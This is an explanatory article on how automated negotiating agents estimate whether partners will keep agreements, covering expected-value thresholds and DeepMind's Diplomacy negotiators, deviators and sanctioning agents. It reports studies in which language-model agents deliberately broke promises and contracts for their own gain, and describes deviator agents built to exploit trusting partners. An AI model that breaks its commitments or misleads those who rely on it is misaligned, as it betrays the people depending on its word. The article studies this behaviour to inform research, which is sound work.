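# How an agent's model of others' compliance shapes the deals it accepts

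## How expected compliance enters the value of a deal

Automated negotiation is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which software agents make deals with each other or with people, such as agreeing on a price, dividing up work, or arranging a joint attack in a board game. Researchers have built such agents since the 1980s and have mostly worked on how to reach a good agreement, including what to offer, when to concede, and when to accept. Whether the parties then keep the agreement is a separate problem. Agreements are often *non-binding*, which means that nothing outside the parties forces them to comply, and each can do something else when the time comes to act.

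*Compliance* means doing what one agreed to do when the time comes. A *breach* is an act against an agreement one has accepted. An agent has to accept or refuse a deal before it knows whether its partner will comply, so its planning must include some assumption about how likely that is. The designer may have written this *compliance estimate* as a number, or it may be an unnoticed assumption in the code, as in a simulation where every agent always complies. *Contextual Trust* (2023) notes that economists tend to think about trust in a similar way, as expecting an acceptable outcome from what someone will do while being unsure that they will do it.

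### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a deal is worth $G$ to the agent if the partner complies and $L$ if the partner breaches. If the agent signs nothing with this partner it can expect $d$, its *no-deal value*. (Negotiators often call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) Write $p$ for the compliance estimate. An agent that wants the highest expected payoff accepts when

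$$pG + (1-p)L > d,$$

which is the same as

$$p > p^* = \frac{d-L}{G-L}.$$

The numerator is what the agent loses, compared with staying out, if the partner breaches. The denominator is the difference in value between a kept deal and a broken one. The threshold only matters when $d$ lies between $L$ and $G$. If even a broken deal is better than no deal, the agent can safely sign with anyone. If a kept deal is no better than no deal, the agent has no reason to sign.

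Suppose an agent has a no-deal value of 10 and two offers from the same partner, of which it can sign one. Deal X pays 30 if the partner complies and 0 if not. Deal Y pays 20 if the partner complies and 9 if not. The threshold probability of compliance is 10/30, about 0.33, for X and 1/11, about 0.09, for Y.

| Compliance estimate | Expected value of X | Expected value of Y | No deal | Best choice |
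|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 9.55 | 10 | no deal |
| 0.20 | 6 | 11.2 | 10 | Y |
| 0.40 | 12 | 13.4 | 10 | Y |
| 0.60 | 18 | 15.6 | 10 | X |
| 1.00 | 30 | 20 | 10 | X |

If the agent's estimate of compliance, $p$, is below 0.09, it refuses both deals. Between 0.09 and about 0.47 (9/19, where $30p$ equals $9 + 11p$) it takes Y, and above that it takes X. Between 0.33 and 0.47, X is better than no deal, but the agent takes Y because Y is better still. The estimate therefore determines which deal the agent signs as well as whether it signs one.

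*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) gives language models this choice in almost the same simple form. In one prompt, both players get 10 dollars if the model declines to trust. If it trusts, it gets 15 dollars with a stated probability; otherwise it gets 8 and the other player gets 22. A model that cared only about expected money would trust if the probability of getting 15 dollars were above 2/7, or about 0.29. In another prompt, the model gets 5 dollars if it declines and either 10 or nothing if it trusts, so the threshold is one half. The stated probability of getting 10 is 46%. Such a model would decline, because trusting is worth 4.60 dollars on average, slightly less than the 5 it gets for declining.

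The formula weighs losses and gains equally and considers only one round. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops both simplifications. In each round of its simulation, 240 investors could stake one unit with a randomly matched trustee. An honoured stake earned $m/2 - 1$, where $m$ is the factor by which the game multiplies investments, and a betrayed stake lost the unit. With $m = 4$, an investor who weighs gains and losses equally should invest only if $p$, the probability that the trustee honours the stake, is above 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 for an investor who counts losses double and falls to 1/3 for one who counts them half. The agents were given neither $p$ nor the formula, and learned by trial and error, through Q-learning, how much each action tended to bring in each situation. The one-round thresholds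 still predicted which types of investor would take part more readily, so an agent can evidently act on a compliance estimate that appears nowhere in its code. Trust began to rise earlier when agents valued future rounds.

### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose the partner's true rate of compliance is 0.2, but the agent assumes it is 1. The agent values X at 30 and Y at 20, so it signs X. It then gets nothing in four cases out of five and earns 6 on average. It would have earned 10 by staying at home, or an average of 11.2 by signing Y.

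This first error, being cheated, gets worse if the partner knows that the agent assumes $p = 1$. A partner who plans to breach can promise any $G$, since it will never have to deliver it, and the agent will pick the largest promise. This weakness is called *exploitability*, meaning how much an agent can lose to the opponent best placed to take advantage of it. Compared with having no deal, the agent risks losing 10 by signing X and 1 by signing Y.

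The second error is to refuse good deals. If the true rate is 0.9 and the agent assumes 0, it keeps its 10 instead of earning an average of 27. Milder suspicion also lowers the agent's earnings, but the loss is easier to overlook. An agent that puts $p$ at 0.4 signs Y, sees its partner comply nine times in ten, and earns an average of 18.9, which is 8.1 less than it would have earned from X. It may well think that nothing went wrong. Experience won't necessarily correct a suspicious agent, because an agent that refuses a deal never sees whether its partner would have complied.

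When an agent wrongly accepts or rejects a single deal, its loss is the distance between the true $p$ and the threshold, multiplied by $G - L$. With X as the only offer, an agent that guesses 0.35 when the true $p$ is 0.30 signs when it should not and loses 1. Precision therefore matters little when $p$ is near the threshold, and the most harmful mistakes are large errors on deals with a wide gap between outcomes. If an agent can only place $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, no single choice is best across that range, so it needs a further rule for choosing.

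Economists have studied both errors in markets. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) describe how weak courts leave parties open to cheating, so they may trade only if they trust each other, and otherwise lose the gains from trade. In *Contracting With Uncertain Level Of Trust*, Braynov and Sandholm (2002) proved that, in their model, a market where agents trust one another exactly as much as they deserve is as efficient as one where everybody is fully trustworthy. Distrust could reduce efficiency significantly. The agent with deals X and Y cannot do as well, since it has only two fixed offers to choose from. An accurate estimate of 0.2 gets it 11.2, not 30, but still turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 1.2 without making the partner any more honest.

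### What an opponent model can estimate

An *opponent model* is an agent's prediction of what another agent wants, believes or will do. The field uses the term for friendly partners too. Three properties of the partner affect a deal. Its preferences determine which offers it will accept, its ability determines whether it can deliver what it promised, and its willingness determines whether it will choose to.

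The last two together make up $p$, which is the chance that the partner is able to comply multiplied by the chance that it complies if able. A supplier who can deliver 90% of the time, and chooses to do so half of those times, has a $p$ of 0.45. A supplier who always delivers when able, but is able only 45% of the time, has the same $p$. The two suppliers are equivalent for the choice between X and Y, but the remedies differ. Easier terms help the second, while the first needs a reason to keep its word. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by timing. When an agent breaks a promise it could have kept, the mismatch between word and action arises after the promise is made, whereas a promise beyond the agent's abilities is defective from the start.

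Separating unwillingness to comply from inability requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) does this with an eleven-week catering contract in which payments and deliveries alternate, with spoilage, lost deliveries and changing ingredient prices. Language-model agents played customer or supplier against a programmed partner that complied as long as they did. The agents, built on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, breached in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and role. Raising the chance that a contract could be fulfilled from 55% to 95% left the breach rate much the same. Telling agents not to breach, or that the parties would meet again, reduced it to between 2.8% and 13.1%. These results suggest that unwillingness, rather than difficulty, caused the breaches,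 at least for customers. An analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of breaches by suppliers, who have to deal with spoilage and changing prices.

In the same study, 15.1% of the contracts that agents negotiated left someone worse off than no deal would have, even assuming both sides complied. Those agents had misjudged $G$, an error unrelated to $p$.

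### Why one partner has many values of *p*

A trust score, which an agent updates from a partner's past conduct, is often a single number, high for honest partners and low for dishonest ones. This is convenient, but *Contextual Trust* reports an objection from the economic literature that theories treating trustworthiness as a personality trait play down how much depends on the situation.

For language models, the objection looks right. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke their commitments in several ten-round games, with copies of the same model playing against each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill and each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish, Llama broke its commitments 98.4% of the time and Claude 26.7%. In the Tragedy of the Commons, where players fish a shared lake that can collapse, Llama's rate was 10.1% and Claude's 53.8%, so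 their reliability ranking reversed. Rates also changed between rounds of the same game. When players contributed to a common pot, GPT broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the tenth.

Part of the explanation is temptation, which *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the payoff from the best available breach minus the payoff from keeping one's word, assuming everyone else keeps theirs. The study tested nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games, and found broken promises in 56.6% of scenarios. Where a breach could benefit the model without harming the group, models made such a breach 72.9% of the time. The rate was 38.4% where the breach would benefit the model but harm the group, and 19.3% where it would help neither. The researchers assigned the promises rather than letting the models make their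 own, so the overall rate may not carry over to deals that a model has bargained for, and the differences between the kinds of breach are more useful here.

Temptation depends on the terms, and so $p$ does too. *Towards Machines that Trust* (2023) writes this into the mathematics of the trust game, in which one player sends a fraction $r$ of its money, the game multiplies the sum by $K$, and the receiver returns a share $\alpha$ with probability $p$, or else nothing. The sender's expected gain is proportional to

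$$(\alpha(r)\,p(r)\,K - 1)\,r,$$

where both $\alpha$ and $p$ may vary with the amount sent. If they stay constant, or grow as powers of $r$, the best policy is all or nothing. Suppose instead that larger sums are more tempting to keep, with $K = 4$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $p = 1 - r$. The expression becomes $(1 - 2r)r$, which is highest at $r = 1/4$ and negative beyond $r = 1/2$. An agent that tried out this partner with very small sums would see almost perfect compliance. If it concluded that $p$ is close to 1 and sent everything, it would lose everything.

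The same mistake is possible with X and Y. Suppose the partner would keep Y with probability 0.9 but X with probability 0.3, because it has more to gain by breaking X. An agent that uses the average probability, 0.6, for both deals values X at 18 and Y at 15.6, so it signs X. Its expected payoff is then 9, which is less than it would have had with no deal. Y would have given it an expected 18.9.

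Even the order of payments can matter. GPT-5.6-Sol, as a customer in the catering experiment, met its obligations on 83% of turns before any breach by the supplier, and yet it breached first in 90% of games, typically by holding back the last payment once all the food had arrived. Sajja and Zimmermann also show a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivering faithfully until the payments still to come no longer covered its costs, and then stopping. (Cases like these show, too, that a single figure for $L$ is a simplification, because a late breach leaves the other side with most of what it bargained for.)

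Whether a partner complies can also depend on what it expects others to do. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one of the games that Shi and colleagues used, a volunteer gets 0, while a player who stays out gets 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. Suppose a player has promised to volunteer and believes that someone else will do so with probability $q$. Breaking the promise is worth $q - 5(1-q)$ on average, which is more than the 0 from volunteering when $q$ exceeds 5/6. To predict what this player will do, an agent has to model the player's beliefs, possibly including its beliefs about the agent. Psychologists and AI researchers call this *theory of mind*. Each side can keep reasoning about what the other thinks, so a designer has to choose how deep the reasoning should go.

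### Research that takes the deal as done

Much of the field has not needed to model compliance because its deals are binding. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) sets out the standard formal model, in which each agent has a utility function that gives a value to every possible agreement, and a reservation value that it receives if there is none. Once all the agents accept an offer, each receives the utility it assigns to that offer. In the notation above, $p$ is 1, so $L$ drops out and the acceptance rule becomes $G > d$.

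Negotiating agents mostly try to learn what the other side wants and how it bargains. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, reviewed opponent models from about 1997 to 2014 and found that they learn just four attributes: which offers the opponent will accept, its deadline, its preferences, and its bidding strategy. They do not learn whether the opponent will carry out the agreement. Later work often models the same attributes. Shymanski (2025), in *ChargingBoul*, describes the runner-up of a 2022 competition, an agent that estimates preferences from how often values recur in the opponent's bids and classifies opponents by how late and how far they concede. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, use a language model to extract hints from what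 negotiators say, but they use those hints to estimate preferences.

Ruling out cheating is useful because it isolates the search for a good agreement from everything else, but it also makes the task much easier. The MiCRO strategy has no opponent model. It lists all possible offers from best to worst for itself and moves one step down the list only when its opponents have made as many new offers as it has. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found that a version for several parties beat the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions. An agent can do well without knowing anything about its partners when they cannot cheat, and a high score in such a contest is no evidence of how the agent would do if they could.

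### Diplomacy, a game of non-binding agreements

*Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game set in Europe before the First World War, is the usual test bed for research on promises that players can break. Players command armies and fleets, and win by controlling 18 of the provinces marked as supply centres, which is a majority. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot push out a defender. But a unit can stay where it is and add its strength to another unit's move or defence, even if that unit belongs to a different player. The side with more support wins, a tie leaves the units where they were, and an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support.

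Players therefore need each other. Before each round of moves they talk in private, and then all of them reveal their orders at once. Nothing they said restricts what they may order. A player who attacks relying on promised support may gain a province if the support comes ($G$). If it doesn't, the attack may bounce, or the supposed ally may move into the territory the attacker left open ($L$). The prospect of playing the round without the ally is $d$.

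Researchers can also remove the risk of non-compliance by enforcing every deal. The 2017 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had a *Diplomacy* league in which a common module chose the moves for every agent and always obeyed the deals they had made, as Tan explains in *Agent Madoff* (2019). Tan's agent scored other players by whether they had supported or attacked it and used the score in deciding which deals to accept, but it did not need to estimate whether they would honour those deals.

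In *Diplomacy* the agent has to estimate $G$, $L$ and $d$. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ legal combinations of moves per turn, too many to work through. The agent relies instead on a learned *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a learned *value function*, which estimates how well each player will do from a given position. To estimate the value of a deal, the agent draws likely moves for all players from their policies, simulates a turn with them, applies the value function to the resulting positions, and averages the results. Running the same procedure without the deal gives $d$.

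If the agent predicts its partner's moves with a policy, the compliance estimate $p$ in that calculation is the total probability the policy gives to moves the agreement allows. If the designer removes all other moves from the simulated partner's options before averaging, $p$ is 1.

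## An agent that treats every agreement as binding: DeepMind's Diplomacy negotiators

Kramár and colleagues, working mainly at the AI company DeepMind, built *Diplomacy* agents called Baseline Negotiators, whose planning sets $p$ to 1 in this way. A Baseline Negotiator keeps every contract it signs and plans as though every other signatory will too. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe these agents as bound by their agreements. The game's rules don't enforce agreements, so the researchers could replace some players with agents that break contracts and see how the negotiators fared.

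### The silent player underneath

The team started with existing agents for No-Press *Diplomacy*, a version of the game in which players cannot communicate, and added a negotiating stage before each move. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues had described such agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). The agents' neural networks first learned to imitate human play from about 150,000 games. They then improved through a form of reinforcement learning that repeatedly searched for moves that did better than the network's own and trained the network to choose them.

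The search procedure, called Sampled Best Response, also chooses the agent's moves during play. It samples candidate moves for the agent from the agent's policy, and likely combined moves for the other six players from their policies. It simulates one turn for every pairing of a candidate with a combined move, scores the resulting positions with the value function, and picks the candidate with the highest average score. All the candidates face the same sample of opposing moves, so none scores well merely because it drew weak opposition.

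In this calculation, a contract can limit the agent's own candidate moves and change the moves it expects from its partner. In a Baseline Negotiator, it does both.

### Contracts and protocols

A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair of sets, $D = (R_i, R_j)$. $R_i$ contains the actions that $i$ may still take on the coming turn, and $R_j$ contains those that $j$ may still take. An action here is a complete set of orders for all of a player's units, and any action outside the set is a breach. In an example that Kramár and colleagues give, Red may not move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move another from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Their other units can do as they like. (A basic deal in the framework that Tan used was narrower, a commitment to give one particular order in one particular season.)

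The researchers tried two protocols for reaching contracts. Under the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, any two players can agree to only one contract, which for *Diplomacy* is a peace treaty. A player breaks the peace by trying to move a unit into a province that the partner occupies, by entering or holding a supply centre that the partner owns, or by helping another unit to do so. Each player decides separately whether to propose peace to each of the others, and a treaty exists only if both sides propose it. A player at peace with several neighbours has to find an action that all of its treaties allow.

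Under the *Propose-Choose* protocol, each player proposes one contract to each of the others, specifying every order that both of them will give. An agent then chooses one contract from up to twelve, six that it proposed and six that it received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same contract, so nobody can have more than one deal per turn. An agent that proposes a greedy contract will probably lose its partner to a player with a better offer. The team also let an agent indicate that it would accept either of the two contracts that it and its chosen partner have proposed to each other. If both partners do so but rank the two contracts differently, the protocol picks one at random.

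### Where the assumption sits

Let $\pi_j(s,a)$ be the probability that player $j$ takes action $a$ in position $s$ when there is no contract. To simulate a partner that has signed, a Baseline Negotiator uses a restricted version of the same policy:

$$\pi_j^{R_j}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'\in R_j}\pi_j(s,a')} & \text{if } a\in R_j\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } a\notin R_j\end{cases}$$

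The agent gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and divides the probability of each allowed action by the allowed actions' original total, so that they add up to 1. That original total is the compliance estimate implied by the unrestricted policy, and dividing by it raises the estimate to 1.

In this invented example, Red shares a border with Green. Red can guard the border or send its units to fight another player, and Green can support Red, hold its position or attack. The last two columns give Red's percentage chance of winning the game.

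| Green's move | Probability without a treaty | Probability with a treaty | Red guards | Red marches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16 | 30 |
| Hold | 0.3 | 0.6 | 16 | 20 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

Without a treaty, Red's average chance of winning is 14% if it guards and 13% if it marches, so it guards. With a treaty, guarding gives it 16% and marching 24%, so it marches and believes its chance of winning has risen by ten percentage points.

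Red would put the same zero in the bottom row even if Green had attacked it after every previous treaty, because a Baseline Negotiator keeps no record of breaches. The formula also makes a milder assumption, that Green's preferences among the allowed moves stay the same. Holding is one and a half times as likely as supporting in both columns, but a Green that had really given up attacking might use its units quite differently.

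Other researchers have used the same device to enforce agreements. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) simulates regions of the world negotiating over climate policy. Its basic version prevents the regions from taking actions that an agreement rules out, so a region that expects perfect compliance is right. In *Diplomacy*, the mask applies only to Red's simulation of Green, and the real Green can still make any legal move.

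### Deciding whether to offer peace

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the agents use a method called *Restriction Simulation Sampling*. For each other player, an agent estimates its chance of winning with and without a treaty, and proposes peace if its chance is higher with the treaty.

The method samples combined moves from all seven players' unrestricted policies, and the agent's average chance over that sample is the no-treaty figure. For the figure with a treaty, the method reuses the sample, redrawing from the restricted policy only those moves by the two prospective partners that would break the peace, and averages again. Both calculations assume, for simplicity, that no other pair of players reaches an agreement.

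Suppose that Red's own policy in the example guards half the time and marches half the time. Red's average chance is 13.5% without a treaty and 20% with one, so it proposes peace. Half of the sampled turns contain an attack by Green, and in those turns the substitution raises Red's chance from 7% to 20% on average. The other half stay exactly as they were. Reusing the sample therefore removes a lot of random noise from the comparison, and it also shows where the estimated value of a treaty comes from:

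$$\text{value of peace} = \Pr(\text{somebody would have broken it}) \times \text{average change when nobody does}.$$

Half of 13 is 6.5, which is the difference between 20 and 13.5. With $p$ fixed at 1, and other things being equal, the method values a treaty most highly when the neighbour is most likely to attack without one. A neighbour with a strong reason to attack before signing probably still has it afterwards, so these are also the treaties that the agent has most reason to doubt.

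Red doesn't have to guess whether Green will accept, because a proposal that Green doesn't match binds neither side. Green runs the same calculation for itself.

### Choosing among many contracts

Propose-Choose is harder because a contract can combine any legal action of one player with any legal action of the other, which gives far too many combinations to examine. The method for this protocol, *Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling*, first samples actions for both players from their policies. It ranks them by a weighted sum of the two players' prospects, with less weight on the partner's, and keeps the best $K$ for each side. Pairing each of one player's $K$ actions with each of the other's gives $K^2$ candidate contracts.

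To compare the candidates, the agents use a rule from economics. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people who can gain by cooperating and asked what each should expect to get. He required a solution that

- never leaves both people worse off than some other available bargain would;
- does not depend on the units in which one measures each person's satisfaction;
- treats people in identical positions identically;
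- stays the same if some of the options that the two did not choose disappear.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the bargain that maximises the product of the two people's gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. We can choose units so that this bargain gives each person a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the bargain (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can then enlarge the set of options to a symmetrical one in which the gains still never add up to more than 2. The efficiency and symmetry conditions select (1, 1) from the enlarged set, and removing the extra options cannot change the choice.

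In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total by one but lower the product to 56.

In Nash's bargaining example, the deal is complete once Bill and Jack swap their goods. Nash assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, but in *Diplomacy* Green can attack Red without Red's consent. Econlib's *John F. Nash* credits him with the distinction between cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements, and non-cooperative games, in which any cooperation has to sustain itself. *Diplomacy* is non-cooperative, but a planner treats it as cooperative if it scores contracts by the Nash product of the gains each side would make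 if both complied.

The following contracts between Red and Green show how the scoring works. Green's no-deal value is a 20% chance of winning, and Red's starts at 14%.

| Contract | Red's chance | Green's chance | Score, Red's no-deal value 14 | Score at 16.5 | Score at 17.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 22 | 24 | 19 | 16.5 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 36 | 21 | 13.5 |
| C | 16 | 31 | 22 | 0 | 0 |

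At first B has the highest score, 36, with a gain of 6 for each side, even though the two sides' chances add up to more under A or C. The rule favours balanced contracts, which helps a proposer whose partner is free to make a deal with someone else.

The other columns are there because 14% is only a first guess at Red's no-deal value. The agent gets this guess by letting Red and Green each pick the best action for itself and simulating the result. But if Red fails to agree with Green, it may still sign with Blue. The method therefore simulates several rounds of bargaining among all the players. In each round it finds the contract with the highest score for every pair, and then moves each player's no-deal value towards what that player could get from its best deal with someone else. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) uses an update of this kind:

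$$d_{\text{new}} = (1-\kappa)\,d_{\text{old}} + \kappa\,(\text{best alternative}).$$

The damping factor $\kappa$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the values move only part of the way in each round, since otherwise the simulated players might keep switching between partners. Suppose Blue would offer Red a contract worth 19%, $\kappa$ is one half, and nothing else changes. Red's no-deal value rises from 14% to 16.5% and then to 17.75%, by which time A has overtaken B. Red holds out for better terms because it has a good alternative.

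The agent proposes the top-scoring contract to each partner. It then scores the contracts on the table using the same no-deal values. If any have positive scores, it compares the best-scoring contract with each such partner and picks the partner whose contract is most favourable to itself. If none has a positive score, it picks the contract it values most among those that beat its no-deal value.

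This update also assumes compliance. The 19% from Blue is what Red would get if Blue kept its word. If Blue would break the contract and leave Red with 8%, Red's bargaining position is much weaker than Red calculates. Red will still press Green for contract A, from which Green gains only two points, and Green may well sign with somebody else. So an agent that trusts everyone can lose a good deal with an honest partner because it overestimates what it would get from a dishonest one.

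### Gains over silent agents

Kramár and colleagues first ran 10,000 games for each mix of one to six Baseline Negotiators with silent agents. Both kinds of agent used the same policy and the same procedure for selecting moves, so any difference in results had to come from the contracts. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

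These ratios may make the negotiators' own gains look larger than they were. The advantage should be largest with six negotiators and one silent agent. If the wins in each game add up to one, a ratio of 2.49 in that mix means that each negotiator wins about 15.6% of games and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven equal players would each win 14.3%, so most of the ratio comes from the poor results of the silent agent, which has no partners.

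Propose-Choose probably did better because it lets two players coordinate exact moves, such as an attack and the support it needs, while a peace treaty only rules moves out. The researchers note that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than peace. They also helped the Propose-Choose negotiators slightly by having them ignore the silent players, so they did not waste their one choice on a partner who could not agree.

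In these games the forecast of perfect compliance was correct. Silent agents signed nothing, and the negotiators who did sign always kept their contracts.

### Agents that break their contracts

The researchers then added two kinds of *deviator*, which negotiate exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does and differ from it only when choosing a move. A *Simple Deviator* ignores any contract it has agreed to. It runs Sampled Best Response with unrestricted policies for all players, so it may keep or break its agreements by accident.

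A *Conditional Deviator* remembers the contract and assumes its partners will keep it. It samples candidate moves from its unrestricted policy and simulates each one against partners whose policies are restricted to what they promised. It also finds the best move that would keep all its contracts. If the best unrestricted move has a higher estimated value, even slightly, the agent breaks the contract. Otherwise it complies.

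Kramár and colleagues played one to six deviators against Baseline Negotiators, again with 10,000 games for each mix. Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often.

The border example shows why a deviator benefits from remembering the contract. If Green is a Simple Deviator, it ignores Red's promise and goes on attacking half the time. Red, having marched, has a 13% chance of winning, only slightly less than the 14% it had without a treaty. If Green is a Conditional Deviator, it uses Red's promise to work out its best reply to a peaceful Red. If that reply is an attack, Green attacks every time and Red's chance drops to 2%.

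Like its victims, a Conditional Deviator thus assumes that its partners will comply. This assumption is accurate among Baseline Negotiators but becomes less so as deviators become more common. The table below shows how many of a deviator's six potential partners keep their contracts. It also shows what each deviator's win rate would be if it won two or three times as often as a negotiator. These percentages are calculated rather than measured, and again assume that the wins in each game add up to one.

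| Deviators in the game | Partners who keep contracts | Each deviator's wins at a ratio of 2 | At a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| 6 | 1 of 6 | 15.4% | 15.8% |

A lone deviator with a ratio of 3 wins a third of all games. Six deviators with the same ratio each win barely more than the 14.3% they would win if everyone were honest, because they mostly compete with each other.

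They also misjudge each other. Suppose that Red is a Conditional Deviator too, and that attacking Green would give it a 30% chance of winning if Green keeps the peace but only 9% if Green also attacks. Red simulates only a peaceful Green, so attacking looks better than guarding (16%) or marching (24%). Green reasons the same way, so both attack, and Red's chance of winning is 9% instead of the 30% it expected. Guarding the border, which the treaty allowed, would have given Red 12%, so with an accurate forecast it would have kept its word purely out of self-interest.

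Even so, a Baseline Negotiator in Red's position would have marched and been left with 2%. Both agents make the same mistake about Green, but the deviator at least has its units on the border. This may be why deviators can stay ahead of negotiators even when most forecasts in the game are wrong.

It also means that the experiment with Conditional Deviators measures the advantage of being free to cheat among players who believe each other, and does not directly measure how much an agent loses by trusting too much. The two agents both expect others to keep their contracts, but differ in whether they will break their own. Measuring the effect of that expectation separately would require an agent that keeps its own word and doubts everybody else's. The team's defensive agents, which turn against a partner after a breach, are a step in that direction. The deviators also proposed the same contracts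 an honest agent would have, so a deviator that chose its offers with the intention of breaking them might do better still.

Win rates also do not show when all players lose the benefits of cooperation, because somebody always wins. If all seven players broke their contracts, each would still win a seventh of the games. Such losses are easier to see where the players' rewards do not have to add up to a fixed total. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) reports a test with identical agents in which the researchers reduced one agent's effort to limit climate change. That agent's reward rose, while the other agents' rewards and the group's welfare fell.

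### Why the forecast both helps and harms

Red expects a treaty to raise its chance of winning from 14% to 24%. Only two of those ten points come from Green not attacking, since Red expects a 16% chance if it signs but still guards its border. The other eight come from marching its units away, which leaves them useless if Green attacks. If Green does break the treaty and attack, Red's chance of winning is 12% if it guarded its border and 2% if it marched.

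An agent that allowed for a breach could choose between these moves. If Green keeps the treaty with probability $p$ and otherwise attacks, marching is better than guarding when

$$24p + 2(1-p) > 16p + 12(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that, Red should sign the treaty and stay at home. A Baseline Negotiator never considers this, because an attack has zero probability in its simulation and guarding against it looks like a waste of units. Replacing the zero with the true figure would keep the eight points when Green is reliable and avoid the disaster when it is not. The fault therefore lies in applying one forecast to every partner. Simply refusing to trust anyone would throw away the gains over silent agents as well.

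Anthony and colleagues point out that, because moves are simultaneous, a player has to be somewhat unpredictable or its opponents can exploit it. They found their silent agents easier to exploit at low *temperature*, a setting that makes a network choose its most probable moves more often. A Propose-Choose contract makes an honest signatory completely predictable to its partner, because it lists every order the signatory will give. This detail helps two honest agents coordinate, but it also lets a partner planning an attack read those orders before choosing its own.

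The silent agents could also be exploited. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, which involved no contracts, the strongest exploiting agent won 48% of its games against six copies of its target. That agent had access to the target's own policy and value function, and the figure is not directly comparable with the deviators' results. But it means that the negotiators inherited some weaknesses from the silent agents they were built on, and that a better compliance estimate would not have protected them from every opponent.

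### Limits of the design

Kramár and colleagues froze the policy and value networks after the initial training, so a Baseline Negotiator could not learn to expect cheating, however often it was cheated. The networks were also trained on a game without communication, so the value function scores only the position on the board and ignores promises. Two identical positions get the same value even if the agent reached one of them by betraying its only ally. This did not hurt a deviator playing against Baseline Negotiators, who would make deals with it again on the next turn anyway. Against partners that remember a breach, the same calculation would overstate the gain from it, because it leaves out the future deals the deviator would lose.

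Each contract covers only the coming turn and only two players. An agent can't offer support now in exchange for support next year, and three players can't jointly agree to stop a fourth. Short contracts also limit the harm from a single breach, because neither side has to carry out a long series of obligations before the other begins. The planner has an exact simulator of the game, so it can compute the exact result of any given set of orders. A player who has promised a legal move can always order it, so every breach in these experiments is a choice.

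The agents do not use natural language. They can propose and choose contracts, but they can't explain an offer, ask a partner about its plans or notice that an answer sounds evasive. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues present software that now lets any general-purpose language model play the full game, including the conversation, without special training. This includes models that run on a user's own computer. A model that talks with its partner has more evidence about whether the partner will comply, but the partner also has more ways to mislead it.

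## Making partners keep agreements: punishment and enforceable contracts

A Baseline Negotiator loses to deviators because it expects every partner to comply. It could lower $p$, its estimate of the probability that a partner complies, or it could keep the estimate and give its partners a reason to comply. Suppose a partner would gain $g$ by breaking a contract now and lose $c$ later because of how others react. A self-interested partner that foresees both will break the contract only when $g > c$. An agent that can keep $c$ above $g$ on every turn can therefore correctly plan as though $p$ were 1.

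### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of defensive agent for *Diplomacy*. Both behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them. A *Binary Negotiator* then makes no more contracts with that partner for the rest of the game. Bachrach and Kramár call this a mild reaction. A *Sanctioning Agent* goes further and changes its own goal. Before the breach it chose moves that gave it the highest estimated chance of winning, $V_i$. Afterwards it maximises

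$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_j$ is the deviator's chance of winning. The number $\alpha$ is the most that the agent will pay, in points of its own winning chance, to take one point from the deviator. At zero the agent is a Baseline Negotiator again, and at a very high value it would wreck its own game to stop the deviator. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.

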